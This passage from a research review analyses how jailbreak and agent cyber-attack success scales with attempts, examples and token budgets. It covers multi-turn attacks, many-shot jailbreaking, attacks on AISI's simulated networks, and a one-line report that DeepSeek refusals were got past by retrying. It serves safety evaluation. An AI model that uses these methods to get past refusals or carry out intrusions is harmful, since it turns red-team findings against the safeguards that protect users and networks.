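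*Risk Under Pressure* gave PAIR and randomly drawn templates ten steps each. PAIR uses feedback to refine its prompt but doesn't show the target its earlier attempts. It had a higher success rate than the templates on Qwen3-4B (98% to 86%) but a lower one on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training (75% to 83%). Results on other models were similarly mixed. This suggests that feedback does not reliably beat fresh attempts, at least when those attempts come from a good set of templates.

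In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much multi-turn attacks gain from a larger budget. They ran five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with at most 10 interactions with the target and no restarts, then with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions. The table gives the results on GPT-5 and counts only responses that three different judges all accepted.

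| Multi-turn attack | At most 10 interactions | At most 50 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 18.3% | 19.0% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 7.6% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 11.3% | 20.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 10.7% | 25.8% |
| X-Teaming | 25.2% | 37.7% |

The attacks that gained most could backtrack repeatedly or restart with a new strategy, so much of their advantage came from extra tries. Crescendo, which gradually steers one conversation towards its goal, hardly gained, although it may not have used all 50 interactions under its original settings.

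Zhang and colleagues then gave Crescendo's prompt writer X-Teaming's rules for repairing and restarting conversations, and repeated runs with the same strategy but different random choices. Success rose quickly over the first few runs and eventually matched that of X-Teaming, which used a new strategy each time. Repeating one good strategy independently can therefore work as well as trying many strategies.

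The content a jailbreak conversation produces may matter more than the back-and-forth. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) condensed jailbreak conversations written by people into single prompts, which succeeded 71% to 96% of the time depending on the model and format. These prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points and used less than half as many tokens on average. The token count leaves out the work of writing the original conversations, and the people who wrote them may have needed the target's responses to find prompts that worked. Once someone has found those prompts, the attack can work without a conversation.

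These results show that conversations can succeed where a single request fails, but they don't show that five turns work better than five fresh attempts of similar quality. A decisive experiment would use the same attacker model, judge and number of target calls in two conditions, and erase the conversation after every attempt in only one. It would also need to test large budgets, because a conversation could do better at five calls and worse at 100, as TAP did against Best-of-N.

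## More examples in the prompt: a power law in loss, a step in success

An attacker can also use the budget to lengthen a single prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real request at the end. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, an ability called in-context learning, so the target may answer as well. The budget here is the number of example exchanges, called shots. Adding shots raises the odds that a single attempt succeeds, unlike repeated sampling, which adds attempts at fixed odds.

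### The original experiment

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the attack on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They used a model without safety training to write the example answers and sent up to 256 examples in one query. With 8 examples, Claude 2.0 complied with at most about 1% of the requests in each of four harm categories. With 205 examples, in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, it complied with 39% to 73%. On yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, every model tested gave the harmful answer almost every time once the prompt held more than 128 examples.

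They also measured the loss, or negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. Its unit is the nat. Loss is useful because it shows progress even when success is too rare to observe. Averaged over requests, it followed

loss = C·n^(−b) + K,

where n is the number of shots and K is a floor that further examples cannot remove. If K is zero, this is a pure power law. Larger models had larger exponents b, so they learned faster from the examples. Loss on harmless tasks, such as trivia and commonsense questions, also fell as a power law, which suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning.

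Anil and colleagues offer a toy mechanism for the power law. In it, one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, averages a signal from all n examples. The variance of that average shrinks as 1/n, so the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n. This explains why a power law might appear, but it gives an exponent of 1 for every model, and the measured exponents varied with model size.

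Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used 100 target requests per dataset and 0 to 48 examples, and averaged the loss over the tokens of each answer. The slopes were shallow; on a set of insulting replies, for example, the log of the loss fell with a slope of only −0.013. The model's behaviour changed much more, as attacks with 4 examples rarely worked but 48 examples made the model highly susceptible.

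### From loss to success

When the harmful answer is a single word, a loss of L nats means the model gives that answer with probability e^(−L). The table shows this probability for a loss of 50·n^(−0.5).

| Shots | Loss in nats | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | 0.0004% |
| 64 | 6.25 | 0.2% |
| 256 | 3.13 | 4% |
| 1,024 | 1.56 | 21% |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 46% |

Each fourfold increase in shots halves the loss, which raises the success probability to its square root. The square root of a tiny number is many times larger than the number, so success rises about 500-fold between 16 and 64 shots. A tester who sends 100 requests at 64 shots would probably still see no successes. Success would then seem to appear suddenly at a few hundred shots, although the loss had been falling steadily.

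This curve looks like a step at the start but then rises slowly. Success reaches 10% at about 470 shots and 90% only at about 225,000. If the floor K is zero, going from 10% to 90% takes 22^(1/b) times as many shots, which is nearly 480 times as many when b = 0.5 and less than 5 times as many when b = 2. A power law in loss therefore produces a sharp rise in success only when its exponent is large.

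Converting loss into a success probability fails for long answers. Anil and colleagues summed the loss over every token of the answer, and for Claude 2.0 on harmful requests the total reached hundreds of nats. A loss of 400 nats would imply a success probability of about 10^(−174), yet the attack often worked, because a judge accepts any harmful answer and the loss measures only the probability of one exact wording.

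Averaging loss across requests causes a smaller error, even for one-word answers. If one request succeeds 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, the true average is 45%, but converting their average loss to a success rate gives 3%. A success curve computed from average loss is therefore too low whenever requests differ in difficulty.

### Examples as evidence

A rival account treats each example as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, suppose that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode. Safety training makes the harmful mode unlikely at the start, and each harmful example makes it more likely. By Bayes' rule, if every example supplies the same amount of evidence e, then

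log-odds of the harmful mode = prior log-odds + e·n.

Converting log-odds to a probability gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if the prior odds are one in a million (−13.8 in log-odds) and each shot adds 0.1 nats, the harmful mode has a probability of 10% at about 116 shots, 50% at 138 and 90% at 160. This is much closer to a step than the power-law example, since going from 10% to 90% takes only 1.4 times as many shots.

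When each shot adds 0.1 nats, the rise takes about 44 shots whatever the prior odds. Lower prior odds make the rise start later. If they were one in a trillion, the midpoint would move from 138 shots to 276.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a similar law for in-context learning in general. In their version, an ideal learner weighs several possible tasks. After n examples, the odds of the demonstrated task against an alternative are

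(ρ⁺/ρ⁻)·(P⁺/P⁻)^(k·n).

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the two tasks, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of a typical example under each task, and k measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. Taking logarithms gives a straight line in n. The predicted probability of the next example is the average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by how likely each task has become.

Zhang and colleagues allow a model in safe mode to comply occasionally and a model in harmful mode to refuse occasionally. The success curve therefore runs from the compliance rate in safe mode to that in harmful mode, and these need not be 0% and 100%.

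### Where the predictions differ

The two accounts differ most clearly in the loss. In the Bayesian example, if the harmful mode always complies and the safe mode never does, the loss is 12.8 nats at 10 shots, 3.8 at 100 and 0.002 at 200. On log-log axes, this loss curves steeply downwards, while a power law is a straight line. A ceiling on success would eventually flatten either curve, so the best place to compare them is between the first examples and the plateau.

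Fitting formulas to whole curves has not shown which account is correct. Arora and colleagues trained small models on synthetic text and fitted four formulas to the first 5% of each curve. The Bayesian law predicted the remaining 95% best, with a normalised error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. They then tested seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on reasoning questions, personality questions and a many-shot jailbreak set. The average errors were 0.160 for a logistic curve in log n, 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning but does not prove it.

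Attack success rates against Claude 2.0 on requests involving deception allow a more direct check. Each formula in the next table has two constants, chosen here to match the results of Anil and colleagues at 16 and 128 shots.

| Shots | Measured | Power law in −log ASR | Log-odds linear in shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 17.3% | 8.5% |
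| 64 | 36.7% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 61.7% | 88.0% |

The power law is closer to the data at every point that the curves were not matched to, although it is too low at 205 shots. The assumption of constant evidence per shot fits badly because the measured log-odds rose by 0.08 nats per shot between 16 and 32 shots but by only about 0.01 nats per shot beyond 64.

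This doesn't rule out constant evidence on each individual request. Suppose every shot adds 0.1 nats, but the prior odds range from one in a thousand to one in a billion. Requests would reach 50% success at between 69 and 207 shots, so the benchmark average would rise gradually even though success on each request rose in a sharp step. To test for this, researchers would need to plot the log-odds of individual requests, which is easiest with yes/no answers.

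### Evidence that grows more slowly than the number of shots

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried to combine the two accounts. They start from the finding that the loss on the nth example falls as n^(−b). Adding this up over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−b), for b below 1. They use this total as the evidence in Bayes' rule, so that

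log-odds = prior log-odds + γ·N^(1−b),

where γ is a constant. With b = 0.5, evidence grows as the square root of the number of shots. If the midpoint stays at 138 shots and the prior odds at one in a million, success goes from 10% at 98 shots to 90% at 186. The step is wider than under constant evidence, but still far narrower than under the power law with the same exponent.

The derivation assumes that the loss on each new example follows a power law, but the final formula implies that this loss falls much faster than a power law once the harmful answer becomes likely. The formula is therefore best treated as an approximation.

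It works well as an approximation. Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on personality questions with 0 to 128 examples, using 100 random contexts per condition. They also changed the model's internal activations along a direction associated with the target personality. This shifted the curve towards fewer or more examples, as a change in the prior odds should. Predictions for conditions left out of the fit correlated with the measurements at 0.98, and predicted midpoints correlated with measured ones at 0.97.

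However, the held-out conditions differed in the strength of the activation change but covered the same range of shots. The high correlations therefore show that the formula interpolates well, not that it can predict success at 1,000 shots from data up to 128. Model size also matters. Llama 3.1 70B began to match the target personality after a few examples, which agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models learn faster from the prompt.

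Zhang and colleagues tested newer models that accept both images and text, with 0, 4, 8 and 12 harmful examples. The table shows their results for text attacks, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% |

On GPT-5.4, the first four examples added about 0.31 nats each to the log-odds of success, and the next eight added about 0.10 each. Image and mixed attacks show the same slowdown on both models. The data therefore fit better if total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples than if each example adds the same amount, as in Zhang and colleagues' simplest formula.

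The fitted logistic curve still predicted held-out success rates with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. This was a fairly easy test, because the held-out cases came from the same experiments and a logistic curve is nearly straight over much of the range they cover. The success rates also start high because the attack had already altered the target requests adversarially, so the experiment provides little evidence about how success first rises from near zero.

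Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of two modes by grouping the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts. Two clusters described the states better than one, three or four. This supports the idea of distinct modes, but it doesn't show that the model moves between them by Bayes' rule.

### What redundant examples do

Examples supply less evidence when they resemble one another. If a prompt repeats the same exchange 100 times, the later copies add little evidence beyond the first few. If N examples carry only as much evidence as √N independent ones, the midpoint in the example with prior odds of one in a million moves from 138 shots to about 19,000.

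Zhang and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for every pair of similar examples. The penalty cannot keep this form for long prompts, because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of examples. If each example adds 0.1 nats and each pair subtracts 0.001, the total evidence peaks at about 5 nats near 100 examples and then declines. That peak is too low to overcome prior odds of one in a million, and adding harmful examples past that point would make the model safer. A penalty that shrinks as examples accumulate would avoid this result.

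Experiments confirm that varying the examples helps. In a text attack on GPT-5.4 with eight examples, drawing them from eight harm categories instead of one raised success from 26% to 42%, a gain of 0.7 nats in log-odds. Anil and colleagues found that examples about discrimination alone failed to elicit deception from Claude 2.0, while examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

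In a separate test on HarmBench, Anil and colleagues also found that the attack worked better when the examples came from the same category as the target request, especially when there were few examples. A curve measured with one mix of examples may therefore shift when an attacker uses a different mix.

### Longer prompts and plateaus

Success does not always keep rising with more examples. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) ran the plain many-shot attack as a baseline on open models from 2024. The table gives the results on 520 AdvBench requests. A request counts as broken if the classifier Llama Guard 3 classified any of three runs as successful.

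| Shots | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 34.2% |
| 16 | 16.2% | 7.1% | 34.0% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 8.9% | 32.1% |
| 64 | 45.0% | 10.6% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 41.9% | 11.0% | 32.9% |

GLM-4-9B reached its plateau within eight examples, and the other two models levelled off far below 100%. Neither account predicts this without an added ceiling. In the power law, the ceiling would be a positive K, and in the other account it would be a harmful mode that often fails to produce a harmful answer. Part of the ceiling comes from the judge. When Ma and colleagues replaced the judge with a list of refusal phrases, Qwen's success rate was between 35% and 46% for every nonzero number of examples.

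The small drop for Llama at 128 shots also appeared on HarmBench. Long prompts may make these models less coherent. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Arora and colleagues saw performance degrade near the end of many models' context windows and left out the last 10% of the window when fitting their curves.

Prompt length can also help the attacker. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared prompts of the same length that contained different numbers of examples. Success depended mainly on length and rose sharply near 131,000 tokens, while the density of examples affected only the point at which the rise began. In both the power-law and the Bayesian account, the number of examples drives success, so neither explains this result. Before attributing a rise at very long prompt lengths to the examples, testers would need to vary length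 and the number of examples separately, for instance by padding a short attack with neutral text.

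## Agents given more steps and tokens: gradual averages built from thresholds

The attacks discussed so far seek a single harmful answer. An attacker can also have a model carry out a whole harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network. Working as an agent, the model runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next action, often over hundreds of calls. The budget is the number of tokens one run may process, counting text again each time the model rereads it. Tests of such agents measure what a model can do more than what it will refuse, and evaluators disabled the safeguards on several of the newest models.

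### Progress through a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that ends with control of a corporate network, and Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither range has defenders who respond to the attack.

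With 10M tokens per run on The Last Ones, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress also grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, increasing by up to 59% from 10M to 100M tokens with no plateau. The 59% appears to be a relative gain, since AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at 100M tokens, about six more than at 10M. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, too few to show the shape of a curve.

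Some later curves do flatten. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a curve as flat if it is gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when the test ends. By that standard, three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100M tokens. The other two had flattened, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview with few steps left to complete.

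No model completed the whole attack until April 2026, when Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version did so in 6 of 10 runs and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, according to the same report. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, compared with 6 and 7 of 10 for the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

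AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planned route of attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one. These results need some caution because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and no security team was watching. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also compatible with any true success rate above about 78%.

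The same change of model looks more gradual when averaged over many tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that average success on a set of end-to-end attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, Sol had no successes and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

### How thresholds average to a straight line

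Larger budgets can produce a smooth average in the same way. Suppose each task has a token threshold, so that an agent always succeeds with at least that many tokens and never with fewer. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a log scale from 1M to 100M tokens, the share of tasks solved with a budget B in that range is

success = ½ · log₁₀(B / 1M).

This gives 15% at 2M tokens, 50% at 10M and 85% at 50M. Each doubling adds 15 percentage points until the average reaches 100% at 100M tokens and stays there. The average grows log-linearly up to that point even though each task has a sudden threshold.

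When average performance is plotted against budget on a log axis, the slope at each budget shows how many tasks have thresholds near it. Thresholds spread evenly along that axis give a straight line, and a bell-shaped spread gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest where thresholds are most common. *EdgeBench* (2026) fits such a curve, a log-sigmoid, to agents' performance against time spent interacting with a task. If some tasks have no threshold because the agent can never solve them, the average stays below 100% with either spread.

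AISI's results on narrower cyber tasks are close to log-linear. In these capture-the-flag tasks, the agent must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, with smaller gains for older models. Raising the budget from 10M to 50M tokens let agents solve another 8% or so of the tasks. This fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the gain in this range is about 11% of tasks per tenfold increase.

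These curves are built from steps because of how they are plotted. McFadyen and colleagues score each run as 0 until it first succeeds and 1 from then on, then average over runs. With 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five runs per task, each model's curve is the average of 355 such steps.

A run can also finish early or late by luck, so this does not show that the thresholds are properties of the tasks. If an agent had the same chance of finishing at every token, its success rate on a single task would rise over the same 22-fold range of token budgets as the success rate on a single request does over repeated attempts. Only a rise over a much narrower range would be evidence of a real threshold.

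According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30M tokens. The two versions of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed it in 12 of 30 runs within 100M tokens. If each run had a constant chance of finishing per token, the probability of no completion before 30M would be less than 1%. The attack evidently requires a minimum amount of work, even in a lucky run.

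### Why thresholds are spread so widely

Longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, *More compute, more capability* plots the fewest tokens any agent used to solve the task against the time a skilled person takes. This minimum grows as human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a set of tasks takes people between one minute and 12 hours, human time varies by a factor of 720, and the minimum number of tokens varies by a factor of 100 to 720. With about as many tasks in each tenfold range of human time, average success would rise linearly with the logarithm of the token budget over two to three tenfold increases. The slope would then depend on the choice of tasks as much as on the model.

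The exponent is uncertain. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These imply a steeper relationship, since with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The fitted exponent may be too low because the plot leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its budget, which probably include the long tasks that need the most tokens.

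Agents also fail on long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5M to 50M tokens extends this horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the newest models. If the token limit were the only cause of failure, a twentyfold increase in budget would extend the horizon at least twentyfold, given exponents of 0.7 to 1.0. The estimated increase is about sevenfold, although the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

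In some fields, extra tokens hardly help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by a language model, all six models McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a security benchmark that tests attacks, rose with spending, but that extra spending made no meaningful difference on BOTS, a security benchmark that tests defence. AISI suggests that tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing whether an exploit runs.

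### Steps completed and whole tasks completed

An attack on a cyber range is completed only if every step succeeds. If each of 32 steps succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of completing them all is r³², which is 3% for r = 90%, 19% for r = 95% and 72% for r = 99%. An improvement of a few percentage points per step can therefore look like a sudden jump in completed attacks.

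The average number of steps completed rises much more gradually than the completion rate. If a run ends at the first failed step and each step has reliability r, the average is r + r² + … + r³², which gives 8.7 steps at 90% reliability, 15.3 at 95% and 27.2 at 99%. Between 90% and 99%, the average about triples, while the completion rate rises 21-fold.

We can also use the same formula in reverse to find the reliability that matches a model's average, and then the completion rate that this reliability implies. The table lists both for The Last Ones with a limit of 100M tokens.

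| Model | Average steps completed | Completion rate implied by equal reliability | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Best closed models, August 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

If the models were equally reliable throughout the attack, we would expect about 25 completions in these 50 runs, but there were only 17. The shortfall in any one row could be due to chance, but all four rows fall short. We would expect this pattern if the hardest steps came late in the attack or if runs reached the token limit partway through.

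Averages alone cannot show why a model stalls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the curve whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

A long chain also narrows the range of budgets over which an agent goes from rarely finishing to usually finishing. Suppose each step takes 2M tokens on average, with a constant chance of finishing per token. The chance of finishing one step rises from 10% to 90% over the usual 22-fold range of budgets. A chain of 32 steps averages 64M tokens, and the chance of finishing it rises from 10% at 50M to 90% at 79M, a 1.6-fold range. Quick and slow steps largely cancel out, so the total varies much less, relative to its average, than a single step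 does.

In this example, the average number of completed steps would grow in proportion to the budget until runs began to finish. The measured averages grow more slowly. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps between 10M and 100M tokens, so each additional step required multiplying the token budget by about 1.45. Either later steps take more tokens, or a growing share of runs get stuck and complete no more steps.

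### One long run or many fresh runs

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can use them all in one run or divide them among several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows average success at each benchmark's full budget, counting ten shorter runs as a success if any succeeded. The last column gives the approximate total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

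| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget where ten runs overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 66% | 72% | 5M to 10M tokens |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 63% | 65% | 9M to 10M tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67% | 70% | 23M to 30M tokens |

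Fresh runs helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where an attempt needs few tokens. On the other benchmarks, splitting the budget into several runs helped only once each run had enough tokens to do the task. Newer models generally gained less from fresh runs, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

HealthBench shows why a curve for longer runs can flatten while more runs still help. Nearly all runs ended before their token limit because the test stopped them once the model kept submitting equivalent answers. A single run can get stuck, as a prompt search can, and a restart gives it another chance. Extra runs help in practice only if someone can recognise the best of ten answers, which is hard for medical advice but easy for a network attack, because the attacker can see whether it worked.

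For The Last Ones, splitting 100M tokens into ten runs of 10M would almost certainly fail, since no model finished with less than 30M. A billion tokens would allow ten full runs of 100M. At the newer Mythos Preview's 60% success rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.99%.

The best length for each run lies between these extremes. If a run of L tokens succeeds with probability q, a total of B tokens pays for B/L runs, and the chance of at least one success is

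1 − (1 − q)^(B/L).

Suppose q, the chance that a single run succeeds, is 5% at 30M tokens, 30% at 60M and 40% at 100M. With 300M tokens in total, ten runs of 30M give a 40% chance of at least one success, five runs of 60M give 83%, and three runs of 100M give 78%. When q is small, the best run length is close to the one that uses the fewest tokens per success. AISI and Irregular found in their tests of difficult cyber tasks that the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget per run increased. Very short runs rarely finish, while very long ones keep spending tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

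DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused cyber tasks in AISI's tests, but a few fresh attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

When each run has a fixed length, the curve for repeated runs follows the same mathematics as repeated sampling. An evaluation that reports only "more compute" can therefore mix the curve for longer runs with the curve for more runs.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

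The chain calculation has a continuous version, which Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied to long tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. Its chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Here the horizontal axis is the length of the task, not the attacker's budget. If the task is twice as long, the chance of success is squared, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two.

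Under this model, called constant hazard, an agent's 50% time horizon is about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. Ord tested this on data from METR, a research organisation that compares agents with people on software and other technical tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models' 50% horizons were generally four to six times as long as their 80% horizons.

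In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate. New fits to METR's data used the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls during the task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The fits gave a k of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. A gap of four to six times between the two horizons corresponds to a k of about 0.8 to 0.6. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

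*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data do not support this conclusion, because averaging over different tasks can make a constant hazard appear to fall. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant on every task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 160 minutes on the other half. Average success falls by 27% as task length goes from zero to 10 minutes, but by only 4% from 160 to 170 minutes, because the agent has almost no successes left to lose on the harder tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao also proves the stronger result that the fitted curves are compatible even with a hazard that rises within each task.

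Repeated runs on the same tasks can help distinguish between the explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. Two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success if the hazard rises during a task, and less likely if it falls. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This suggests large differences between tasks that their length does not capture.

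Even this method assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption by giving the small open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous answer. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. Three further experiments, one with the open model gpt-oss-20b, found the same effect. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

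The error rate also rose within the longer chains. If it had been constant or falling, average success over all 48 steps would have been at least as high as the average of the squared success rates over the first 24. It was about 50 percentage points lower. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports an accelerating hazard, but its projections, which use an average reliability of 61% per step, give 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. A single chain with 61% reliability per step would succeed only 2% of the time at 8 steps, so the projections presumably average over models or tasks with very different reliabilities.

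Calculations like r³² therefore become unreliable when r is estimated from short tasks. In Zhao's experiments, using the reliability from short chains would have overestimated success on long ones. Errors may accumulate more slowly for agents on a cyber range because, unlike the models in those experiments, they can run commands to retry failed steps. But an agent in a long attack also accumulates a history of commands and results, so extra tokens may make each later step less reliable even as they allow more retries.

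## Hard requests, impossible requests and judge errors

The candidate curves differ mainly in what they assume about the requests that are still unbroken when a test ends. In the Best-of-N experiment, 18 of the 159 requests were unbroken after 10,000 attempts on GPT-4o, and about 80 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of these may be very hard for the attack to break, and others impossible. Some may also have been broken but misclassified by the judge, while other requests are wrongly counted as broken.

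### What zero successes can show

The table shows how little a run of 10,000 failures reveals about very small values of p, the single-attempt success probability.

| Single-attempt success probability | Chance of no success in 10,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | almost 100% |
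| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | almost 100% |

Ten thousand failures are good evidence that p, the chance of success per attempt, is below about 3 in 10,000, since a higher p would have produced a success at least 95% of the time. But they barely distinguish a p of zero from a p of 1 in 100,000, because they are only 1.1 times as likely if p is zero. An attacker with a million attempts would almost certainly succeed if p were 1 in 100,000, but would never succeed if it were zero.

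### How fits treat unbroken requests

Dropping unbroken requests before fitting a curve makes the predicted failure rate fall too fast. Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* compared two ways of fitting the barrier model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fitting each request separately meant leaving out those with too few successes, and the 80 of 100 requests that remained had an average barrier of 2.05. A fit to all 100 gave an average of 2.75. The difference is largest among the hardest requests. If barriers are Gaussian, 1.4% of requests have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success under the full fit, compared with 0.02% under the separate fits.

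Another option is to keep the unbroken requests and assume they can never break. Hughes and colleagues did this when they resampled their data, and they say it is one reason their forecasts were often too low. They then gave each unbroken request a small random probability, between the lowest they had estimated for any broken request and about a thirtieth of that. This cut the forecast error for text attacks from 5.0 to 3.3 percentage points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With image attacks, however, it made the forecasts 32 points too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points too high for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The forecasts therefore depended heavily on the probabilities assumed for unbroken requests.

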